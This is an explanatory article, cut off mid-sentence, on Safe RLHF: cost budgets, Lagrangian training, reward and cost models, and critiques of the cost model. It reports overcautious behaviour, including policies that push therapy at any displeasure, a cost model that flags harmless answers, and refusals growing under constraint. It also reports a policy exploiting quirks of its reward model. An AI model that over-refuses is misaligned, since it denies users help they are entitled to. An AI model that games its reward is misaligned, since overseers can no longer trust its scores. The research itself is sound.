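# Training language models for safety under a cost budget: Safe RLHF and its successors

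## What does it mean to train a language model under a cost budget?

A language model that answers questions from the public should give useful answers but not harmful ones, such as instructions for hurting someone. Training under a cost budget is one way to pursue both aims. Developers first build a reward model, which rates how helpful an answer is, and a cost model, which rates how harmful it is. They then train the language model to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost at or below a chosen limit, the cost budget.

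*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought this scheme to language models. The Peking University group combined safe reinforcement learning, which limits what a trained system may do while it pursues a goal, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. Other researchers adopted their formulation, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as the standard form of the constrained problem. Most of the method comes from ordinary RLHF.

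### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF has three steps, which Lambert (2026) covers at length in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's question. Second, they collect human preferences, usually by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to those choices. Third, they apply reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model in training is usually called the policy, meaning a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several stages in training a chat model, alongside, for example, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can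 check.

The weak point is the reward model, which is only a proxy for human judgement. In an experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against the first model and evaluated it with the second. The two models' scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher than the second's, presumably because the policy had learned to exploit quirks of the first model.

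Hence the KL penalty, a charge for moving the trained model's answer probabilities away from those of the starting model. With the penalty included, RLHF maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $R$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. KL (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy piles probability onto answers that the starting model seldom gave. The weight $\beta$ sets the price: a large $\beta$ keeps the model close to home, while a small one lets it chase reward.

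### Advantages and PPO's clipped objective

A raw score is an awkward training signal because a reward of 1 may be good or bad, depending on what the model usually gets for that prompt. Optimizers therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than expected.

Suppose a question about getting past a door lock has only three possible answers, all equally likely at the start of training. A full set of break-in instructions earns a reward of 2, a safe partial answer (how locks work, when to call a locksmith) earns 1, and a refusal earns −1. The average is about 0.67, so the advantages (each reward minus the average) are +1.33, +0.33 and −1.67. Training on reward alone makes the first two answers more likely and the refusal less likely, and the push against the refusal is the strongest. Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so the classic method trains a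 second network, the critic, to predict the expected score at each token (the word fragments a model writes in).

How far should one batch of answers move the model? Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gave the answer that RLHF inherited. Their method, PPO, reuses each batch for several small updates, which saves data but can carry the policy much too far on stale evidence. To prevent that, PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. It then maximizes the clipped objective

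$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

Here $A_t$ is the token's advantage, and the clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Schulman and colleagues suggest an $\epsilon$ of 0.2.

The formula is easier to follow if each of the three answers above is treated as a single token. The break-in instructions start with a probability of one third and a positive advantage, so raising their probability raises the objective until it reaches 0.40. At that point the ratio is 1.2, and raising the probability further in this batch gains nothing. The refusal has a negative advantage, so lowering its probability raises the objective until it reaches about 0.27. The minimum in the formula matters when an update goes the wrong way. If the refusal's probability rose to 0.50, a ratio of 1.5, the clipped term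 would be −2.0 and the unclipped term −2.5. PPO uses the lower value, so clipping does not weaken the push to bring the probability back down. After the updates for a batch, the model writes new answers and the ratio starts again from 1, with the clipping range now measured from the new probabilities.

In the original tests, on seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best variant with a KL penalty instead of the clip averaged 0.74, and using neither safeguard averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. Because these tests used simulated robots, the case for PPO on language models rests on its later record, though the rationale has held up. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the clip as a low-compute approximation to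 a trust region, the zone around the old policy within which an update is safe to make.

RLHF with PPO commonly uses both the clip and the KL penalty. The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but many small moves could still take it far from the starting model. The KL penalty discourages this by penalizing the policy's total distance from that model.

### Why helpfulness and harmlessness pull apart

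All of this assumes a single score. Anthropic's team collected two kinds of preferences. In one task, crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer; in the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer. A preference model (their name for a reward model) trained only on the first kind did significantly worse than chance on the second, and the reverse was also true. A model that had learned nothing about harm would get half the comparisons right, so the model trained on helpfulness must have tended to score the more harmful answer higher. Likewise, the model trained on harmlessness tended to score the less helpful answer higher.

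Helpfulness and safety can conflict. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, an example Dai and colleagues use, a complete and well-organized reply is more helpful but a refusal is safer. Refusal is also easy to learn. Bai and colleagues point out that a model can score very well on provocative prompts with little more than "I can't answer that", provided it can recognize such prompts, whereas being helpful takes skill. Some of their early policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The data made this worse because the crowdworkers had picked out the more harmful answers, so the models saw plenty of examples of what to avoid and hardly any of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. The team partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which amounts to adjusting the balance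 between helpfulness and safety by hand.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found the same conflict in reward models. For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, they trained 54 models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both. The harmlessness-only models were correct on about 99% of test prompts that call for a refusal, but on only about 6% of those that deserve a proper answer. The models trained on both goals often did worse than the specialists. Of the cases that at least one specialist judged correctly, they got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This is a demanding standard, because two specialists with opposite biases will together get many cases right. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and size seems to help. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness data tenfold,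 accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Larger reward models are better at distinguishing the two kinds of request, but someone still has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for a given amount of safety.

### A weight or a limit

One way to decide is to use a weighted sum. Developers use ordinary RLHF to train the model on $R - \nu C$, where $C$ is the cost model's score and $\nu$ is a fixed weight. Choosing $\nu$ is hard because learned scores have no natural unit. Developers can't tell what a weight of 2 will do until they have trained a model with it and looked at the answers.

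The other way starts from a remark by Bai and colleagues that harmlessness often "acts as a constraint on helpfulness". Developers fix the level of harm they will accept and let training find the most helpful model within it:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le b$$

Here $b$ is the cost budget. It is easier to interpret than $\nu$ because Dai and colleagues build their cost model so that a positive score means unsafe and a negative score means safe. Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less, and they first wrote the constraint that way. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, which is why there is an expectation sign in front of the cost.

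This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process. In the unconstrained version, which is the standard model of reinforcement learning, a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The constrained version adds one or more other scores, each with a threshold that its expected total must meet. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives the example of a government that must limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive.

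The same post explains that without constraints, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. With a constraint, the best policy may have to randomize between a rewarding action that exceeds the limit and a less rewarding one that stays within it, because the mixture can meet the limit exactly on average. For a chatbot, this kind of randomizing means giving the harmful answer some of the time.

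### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

PPO cannot work with a constraint directly, since it needs one number to push up. The Lagrangian method, a standard tool of optimization, supplies that number by putting a price on cost:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[C]-b\right)$$

The formula can be read as a game between two players. The first chooses the policy to maximize the total, and the second chooses the multiplier $\lambda$ to minimize it. If the policy exceeds its cost budget, the bracket is positive and the second player can lower the total without limit by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays under budget, a positive $\lambda$ would raise the total, so the second player sets it to zero. The first player therefore does best by maximizing reward within the budget.

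In practice the two players take turns. With $\lambda$ fixed, the policy trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, as it would on any other score. Then $\lambda$ rises if the average cost was over budget and falls if it was under, but never below zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this alternation as the usual practice in constrained RLHF. The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, presents it in *Lagrangian Methods* as an ordinary training loop that also reduces the reward when the system violates the constraint and slowly updates the penalty factor. Safe RLHF follows this pattern with PPO as the optimizer, though its loss has some further modifications.

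### Three answers and a budget of zero

For a fixed multiplier the best policy has a simple form. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that it is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This policy gives each answer a probability equal to the starting model's probability times the exponential of the answer's net score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. They also show that the policy's average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so a search for the right multiplier can move in one direction until the budget is met. At that point $\lambda$ is what economists call a shadow price, the rate at which the objective would improve if the budget were loosened slightly.

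Suppose each of the three answers to the door-lock question has a cost as well as a reward. The full harmful answer has reward 2 and cost 3, the safe partial answer has reward 1 and cost −1, and the refusal has reward −1 and cost −3. The KL weight $\beta$ is 1 and the budget is 0. Since all three answers start out equally likely, their final shares are proportional to exp(reward − λ·cost).

| Policy | Full harmful answer | Safe partial answer | Refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
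|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| λ = 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 1.64 | 1.75 |
| λ ≈ 0.37 | 33% | 53% | 15% | 1.03 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | 2% | 49% | 49% | 0.05 | −1.88 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100%.)

The starting model is within budget, but training it for reward alone ($\lambda = 0$) raises the probability of the harmful answer to 71% and the average cost to 1.75. The multiplier $\lambda$ then starts to rise. If each update increases it by a tenth of the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget, and the policy converges fully between updates, the first update raises $\lambda$ to 0.175, which lowers the average cost to 0.97. The second raises $\lambda$ to about 0.27. The multiplier eventually settles near 0.37, where the average cost just meets the budget.

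This fully solves the problem as stated, yet a third of the answers are still full break-in instructions. The budget covers only the average, so the negative costs of the safe answers offset the positive cost of the harmful ones. The harmful answer adds about 0.97 to the average cost, the partial answer subtracts 0.53, and the refusal subtracts 0.45. The refusal subtracts nearly as much as the partial answer, despite being given less than a third as often, because its cost is so far below zero.

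Refusals have more than quadrupled, from 3.5% to 14.9% before rounding, while the partial answer has only doubled. This is because of the exponential form, in which a multiplier of 0.37 scales the refusal's weight by about 3 and the partial answer's by about 1.4. The refusal is the least helpful of the three, yet it gains the most in relative terms because the multiplier keeps rewarding extra safety well past the point where an answer is already safe.

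The KL penalty makes the mixture better than always giving the safe partial answer, which would do no harm and get a reward of 1, almost the same as the mixture's 1.03. Putting all the probability on one of three equally likely answers incurs a penalty of about 1.10 (the logarithm of 3), which is more than the reward, whereas the mixture's penalty is only 0.11. Without the KL penalty, the best policy within budget would be 25% harmful answers, 75% partial answers and no refusals. So in this example the refusals remain because of the KL penalty, but the harmful answers would be there without it, because they raise the reward and the budget leaves room for them.

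Dropping the KL penalty also creates a problem that the blog post on constrained decision processes warns about. The right multiplier is then 0.25, which gives the harmful answer and the partial answer the same net score of exactly 1.25. A model trained on the weighted sum could give the harmful answer every time without lowering its score, so the correct weight alone does not determine the correct policy. The KL penalty breaks such ties. With the penalty in place and both scorers fixed, a weighted sum with a weight of 0.37 has exactly the same best policy as the budget of zero. In theory, then, the constraint adds a way of finding the weight, but whether that produces better models in practice is disputed.

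## How are the separate reward and cost models built?

In the door-lock example, the rewards and costs were given. In practice, both come from people who read and compare answers. Unlike ordinary RLHF, Safe RLHF asks these people about helpfulness and harm separately.

### Two stages of annotation

Crowdworkers first check a question and one answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm. They label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Then they see several answers to the same question, with their safety labels, and rank them once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness.

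The same research group used this scheme for a companion dataset, and *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the workers' instructions. For the helpfulness ranking, workers ignore law and morality, so a more detailed crime plan counts as more helpful. For the harmlessness ranking, a flat refusal is safe, but an answer that adds advice, objective facts or the legal position is safer. (In the door-lock example, the refusal had the lowest cost, but a worker following these instructions might well have ranked the advice about locksmiths as safest.) Unsafe answers must always rank below safe ones, which keeps the rankings consistent with the labels.

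The safety label covers the question and answer together because whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. Under the guide, "I agree!" is unsafe as a reply to an antisemitic claim. A question about how to shoplift can be part of a safe pair if the answer explains the legal risk.

For the first two weeks, workers judged safety and ranked the answers in a single pass. They disagreed with the researchers so often about what counted as harmless, especially on topics such as gun control, that much of the ranking data was unusable. The group then split the task into two stages and added the 14 categories, which raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

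Dai and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask about helpfulness and harm separately by having workers rank the answers from the first training round on a single overall scale. Workers agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on that scale, against 69.0% for helpfulness alone and 66.5% for safety alone. On inspection, the researchers approved less than 80% of the single-scale rankings, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones. This is decent evidence that separate questions help, but the gain may not be dependable. In the larger release of BeaverTails, where workers also ranked the two qualities separately, agreement was only 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single scale. Workers found the plain safe-or-unsafe label much easier and agreed on it 81.7% of the time.

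That larger release contains 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. Most of the questions come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers, and about 55% of the labels are "unsafe". *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) followed with 265,000 labelled pairs and 166,800 preferences. It expanded the scheme to 19 harm categories and three severity levels, and people and an AI model annotated the data jointly to make the labels more consistent.

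They also trained each of three small models twice, once on separate rankings and once on a single overall ranking. With separate rankings, the trained models beat their starting models on harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, compared with 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8% with the single ranking. Some of the difference may come from the training method, because they used Safe RLHF with the separate rankings and ordinary RLHF with the single ranking.

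### From comparisons to a reward

A ranking gives an order, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

In the door-lock example, the full break-in instructions have a reward of 2 and the refusal has a reward of −1. The difference is 3, so the formula gives a 95% chance that a worker will call the instructions more helpful. If the instructions are instead compared with the partial answer, which has a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the chance is 73%.

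Training adjusts the reward model until such predictions fit the workers' choices. If $y_w$ is the answer that a worker preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Dai and colleagues start from LLaMA-7B, which is the same size as the model they later train, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. A prediction made with 95% confidence adds about 0.05 to the training loss if the worker agrees and about 3 if the worker disagrees.

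This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every reward would leave it unchanged, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning. This doesn't harm training for helpfulness, because the advantage subtracts the expected score. But a cost budget sets a fixed limit, which is useless if the whole scale can shift.

### Giving zero a meaning

The safety labels fix the scale. The cost model has the same architecture as the reward model, but its loss contains a classification term as well as a ranking term:

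$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_+)-C(x,y_-)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_+C(x,y_+)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_-C(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_+$ is the answer a worker ranked as more harmful, and $y_-$ is the less harmful one. Each $s$ is an answer's safety label, +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. The first term is Bradley–Terry again, but with the more harmful answer as the "winner". The second term trains the model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe answers a negative one.

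Dai and colleagues show that the second term is also a Bradley–Terry comparison. It compares the real answer with an imagined borderline answer to the same prompt, which sits exactly between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The probability that the real answer is more harmful than the borderline one is $\sigma(C-0)$, or $\sigma(C)$. A label of "unsafe" means that the real answer is the more harmful of the two, and "safe" means that it is the less harmful. Nobody has to write the borderline answer, because the label already gives the result of the comparison.

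This makes a budget of zero meaningful. If the classification term acted alone, a cost of 3 would correspond to a 95% chance that a worker calls the answer unsafe, a cost of −1 to 27% and a cost of −3 to 5%. The ranking term shifts the scores away from these values because it also pushes answers apart within the safe group and within the unsafe group.

### How often the models are right

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, each time collecting answers from the latest model and fitting new reward and cost models to them. They also fitted one reward model and one cost model to the data from all three rounds, and used this pair only for evaluation.

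| Accuracy on test data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 70.4% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% | 85.8% |

Ranking accuracy in the mid-70s is better than it sounds, because disagreement among the workers limits how high it can go. Suppose each worker matches a common consensus with the same fixed probability. If two workers agree on 69% of helpfulness rankings, each matches the consensus about 81% of the time, and even a perfect predictor of the consensus would match a single worker's ranking only that often. The same calculation gives a limit of about 79% for the safety ranking. By this rough estimate, the models for the individual rounds are within a few points of the best accuracy such data allow.

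The fall in safety classification accuracy, from 95.6% to about 85%, is more concerning because the budget relies on the sign of the cost. By the third round, the cost model put about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero. This is probably because the data became harder. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts on which the previous model had failed, and the answers came from a model that produced fewer obvious violations. Each round's accuracy was measured on that round's own test set, so the table cannot show whether the later cost models were worse or were only tested on harder data.

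Human ratings give some independent support for using zero as the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe answers. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of answers on a scale where 3 or below meant unsafe. The cost model's average score crossed zero between grades 3 and 4, which matches the human boundary. Because this is an average over many answers, the model could still misclassify many individual ones.

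### Can rankings push a safe answer above zero?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost model's loss is flawed in principle. A prompt with $k$ answers has $k(k-1)/2$ pairs to rank but only $k$ safety labels, so ten answers give 45 pairs and 10 labels. As $k$ grows, they argue, the rankings outweigh the labels, and a safe answer can get a positive cost because workers kept comparing it with even safer ones. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces this loss with a plain classifier and the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty.

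They illustrate this with five answers. One answer is very safe and has a fixed cost of −0.9. Another is also safe but slightly more harmful, and the question is what cost $C$ it will get. All 10 comparisons rank it as more harmful than the first answer, and 5 label terms call it safe, so the part of the loss that depends on $C$ is

$$-10\log\sigma(C+0.9)-5\log\sigma(-C)$$

The comparisons push $C$ up with a total force of $10\,(1-\sigma(C+0.9))$, and the labels push it down with a force of $5\,\sigma(C)$. The two balance at a cost of about 0.12, just on the unsafe side (Pandit and colleagues round it to 0.1). With four answers, there are 6 comparisons and 4 label terms, and the balance is at about −0.12, on the safe side. Pandit and colleagues' arithmetic is therefore right, and the safe answer's cost first becomes positive at five answers.

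But this set-up does not match the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down, in which the classification term runs over pairs, as the ranking term does. An answer that appears in 10 comparisons therefore gets 10 label terms as well as 10 ranking terms. With equal numbers of each, they balance at $C=-0.45$, half the other answer's score, however many answers there are.

The result holds more generally. Suppose the highest-cost safe answer to a prompt has a cost above zero. Each label term pushes that cost down with a force of more than one half, and comparisons with unsafe answers also push it down. Each comparison with another safe answer pushes it up with a force of at most one half, because the first answer already has the higher cost. The cost therefore cannot settle above zero, however many comparisons there are.

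The loss printed in *BeaverTails* is closer to what Pandit and colleagues had in mind, since it has one label term per answer. But it averages the comparisons and the labels separately, so extra comparisons add no weight. Each answer's comparisons together count twice as much as its label, however many answers there are. The counterexample has the same two-to-one ratio, so whether it holds for this loss depends on its other assumption, that the safer answer stays at −0.9.

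Nothing holds the first answer's cost in place, because its label and its comparisons both push it down. As it falls, the second answer's cost can fall too, and the loss keeps shrinking as both costs drop and the gap between them widens. Dai and colleagues stop this kind of drift in the later rounds with a small penalty on large scores, equal to 0.01 times the square of the score. When this penalty is added to each label term in the counterexample, with its 10 comparisons and 5 label terms for each answer, the two costs settle at about −4.9 and −1.9, which are both clearly safe.

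A second worked example in the same paper makes a simpler mistake. It enters the safe answer as the "winner", whereas in the cost model's data the winner is the more harmful answer. The example gives the safe and unsafe answers sensible costs (−0.92 and 2.61) but reports a large Safe RLHF loss, about 12.2. With the roles corrected, the loss is about 0.44.

So the counterexample fails, but a weaker form of the complaint holds. In the first calculation, the labels alone would have pushed the second answer's cost far below zero, and the comparisons kept it at −0.45. Rankings therefore affect how low a safe answer's cost is, and that cost counts toward the average that the budget limits. A real cost model also cannot set each answer's score freely, because the same network produces all the scores and the labels are noisy. Experiments are needed to show whether it misjudges safe answers in practice.

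### Does the cost model react to words?

Pandit and colleagues' experiments, which are harder to dismiss, show Safe RLHF's cost model scoring harmless answers as unsafe. In one case, a user writing a book asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The answer says that it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this reply 0.80, on the unsafe side, while the CS-RLHF classifier scored it 0.05. The cost model gave 0.70 to an answer that refused to explain social engineering (tricking people into giving up information) and called it "dangerous and unethical". It also scored a list of ways to kill time at an airport, such as reading and people-watching, as unsafe at 0.59.

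Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model responds to alarming words and misses the meaning. That fits the examples, but the cost model reads the question along with the answer, and most of these questions contain the alarming word themselves. A plain refusal to suggest a good place for a murder scored 0.985, while an answer that described how to smuggle information past surveillance, which human reviewers called unsafe, scored only 0.839. A refusal clearly shouldn't score worse than compliance, but showing that vocabulary causes the error would require changing a single word and keeping the rest of the question and answer the same.

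The pattern also appears on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers approved the Safe RLHF model's answers to 221 of the harmless prompts. The CS-RLHF classifier approved 225, and Safe RLHF's own cost model approved 18.

The most puzzling figures come from Pandit and colleagues, who report results for the cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data. It caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for an accuracy of 57.8%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 84.5% and 95.6%. It is very unlikely that both groups used the same model in the same way. When Dai and colleagues plotted the costs of answers from Alpaca-7B, the model they started from, the costs fell almost evenly on either side of zero, and human workers judged 53% of that model's answers harmful. A cost model that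 flagged nine in ten safe answers would have put nearly all the answers on the unsafe side.

One possible explanation is a misplaced threshold. Pandit and colleagues report Safe RLHF scores that all lie between 0 and 1, but the original cost model can output any number, so they presumably rescaled the scores. A threshold set too low after rescaling would flag every unsafe answer and most safe ones, as in their results. However, a misplaced threshold would not explain why the murder refusal scored higher than the surveillance answer, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. The keyword examples therefore deserve more weight than the 57.8% figure.

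### A plain classifier as the cost

Pandit and colleagues built the CS-RLHF cost model without rankings. They fine-tuned the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat, which had already been through safety training, to output the probability that an answer is unsafe. They used 2,500 labelled examples from a set of about 3,680, most of which a human expert wrote. The set deliberately includes harmless answers with sensitive words, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

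On a held-out test of 48 answers, the classifier was 98% accurate. In a larger check on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the classifier marked 786 safe, and human experts agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model marked 94 safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The experts therefore agreed with about nine in ten of each model's safe labels, but Safe RLHF's cost model identified at most 12% of the safe answers. Pandit and colleagues also retrained their classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and tested it on the 1,000 examples described above. It got 97% right, wrongly flagging 22 safe answers and missing 8 unsafe ones.

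That is a good case for using classifiers to judge safety, but the cost model must also guide the language model's updates during training. A classifier that is sure two answers are unsafe gives both a probability close to 1, even if one is far worse, whereas rankings distinguish them. Dai and colleagues argue that the cost model gets its direction from rankings and the boundary between safe and unsafe from labels. When they used a safety classifier's raw output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss.

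*BeaverTails* gives numbers for a similar comparison. Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category, and had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with those of Alpaca-7B.

| Source of the cost | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities | 74.0% | 64.5% |
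| Average of 14 classifier probabilities | 69.4% | 59.1% |

The averaged version was a weak baseline because an answer that certainly belongs in one category and no other would average only 1/14, or 0.07, however bad it was. Taking the highest probability avoids this problem, but that version still lost by 18 points on harmlessness.

Pandit and colleagues found the opposite when they kept Safe RLHF's training method but used their own classifier as the cost model. On their own test prompts, the share of answers that people judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, it rose from 57% to 71%, and the share judged both safe and helpful rose from 47% to 64.5%.

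The two results can be reconciled because the classifiers had little in common. The CS-RLHF classifier made a single overall judgement, started from a model with safety training and learned from examples chosen to expose the errors that its developers had noticed in Safe RLHF. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, even if the ranking term does no harm. A cleaner test would start two cost models from the same model and fit them to the same data, one with the ranking term and one without, then train a language model against each.

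## How does Safe RLHF train the model, step by step?

After training the reward and cost models, Dai and colleagues freeze both and use them to train the language model with PPO-Lagrangian. This algorithm applies PPO to reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and updates $\lambda$ during training. It uses six networks. The policy and two critics are trained, while the reward model, the cost model and the copy of the starting model used for the KL penalty stay fixed. Ordinary RLHF with PPO uses four networks because it has no cost model or cost critic.

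### Scoring an answer

Each step begins with a batch of prompts, and the policy generates two answers to each one. It samples at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words somewhat more common, so the two answers are more varied. The reward model and the cost model each give every finished answer one score. Both scores go to the answer's last token, and earlier tokens get zero because the two models score only complete answers.

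The KL penalty works differently, because it applies at every token. If $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, the charge is proportional to

$$k_t=\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})}$$

which is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the starting model did. In the 2023 version of the paper, Dai and colleagues split this charge evenly, taking half from the reward and adding half to the cost:

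$$\hat r_t=\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R(x,y)-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t,\qquad \hat c_t=\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,C(x,y)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

Here $T$ is the last position, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. With $\beta=0.1$, if a token is twice as likely as it was under the starting model, its reward falls by about 0.035 and its cost rises by the same amount.

The reason for the split lies further on, where the algorithm combines the two scores and divides by $1+\lambda$. The combination works out as

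$$\frac{\hat r_t-\lambda\hat c_t}{1+\lambda}=\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{1+\lambda}-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t$$

so the KL charge is the same whatever the multiplier is. If the whole charge sat on the reward, it would shrink to a sixth of its size at $\lambda=5$. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024, Dai and colleagues put the full $\beta$ on both the reward and the cost, which makes the combined charge $\beta$, as in ordinary RLHF. Both versions list the same $\beta$ of 0.1, so they disagree by a factor of two about how tightly the penalty held the model.

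Either way, the policy is solving a slightly different problem from the Lagrangian in the door-lock example. Dividing the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ wouldn't change which policy is best, but this division leaves out the KL penalty, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward rises with $\lambda$. In the published version, that weight is $\beta(1+\lambda)$. For the three door-lock answers, with $\beta=1$ and a budget of zero, the multiplier settles at about 0.36 and the refusal gets 18% of the probability, up from 15%. The change is small because the multiplier is small. At $\lambda=5$, the penalty would weigh six times as much relative to the reward as it does at $\lambda=0$.

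### Two critics, two advantages

The optimizer needs to know which tokens deserve the credit or blame for a score that arrives only at the end. At every position, one critic predicts the reward still to come and the other the cost. Both sets of predictions go into generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a standard method that looks at how each token changes the forecast. For reward, and without discounting later scores, it is

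$$\delta_t=\hat r_t+V^r_{t+1}-V^r_t,\qquad A^r_t=\delta_t+\kappa\,\delta_{t+1}+\kappa^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

where $V^r_t$ is the reward critic's prediction just before token $t$ and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count. The cost advantage $A^c_t$ has the same form, with $\hat c_t$ and the cost critic. When $\kappa=1$ the sum collapses to something simple: the score that the rest of the answer actually earned, minus the critic's prediction.

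Suppose the model answers with the full break-in instructions, which have a reward of 2 and a cost of 3 if we ignore the KL penalty. Before the first token, the critics can only predict the average reward and cost for the prompt, which are about 0.67 and −0.33 at the start of training. The first token therefore gets a reward advantage of 1.33 and a cost advantage of 3.33. Suppose this token already makes it clear that instructions will follow, and the critics now predict a reward of 1.9 and a cost of 2.8. The next token's advantages are then only 0.1 and 0.2, so the token that determined the kind of answer gets most of the credit for the reward and most of the blame for the cost.

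This precision depends on the critics, which learn at the same time as the policy. An inaccurate critic assigns credit to the wrong tokens, and Safe RLHF uses two critics, either of which can be inaccurate.

### Combining reward and cost

Each advantage goes into its own copy of PPO's clipped objective, with a minus sign in front to make it a loss, which the optimizer makes as small as possible. The cost loss is

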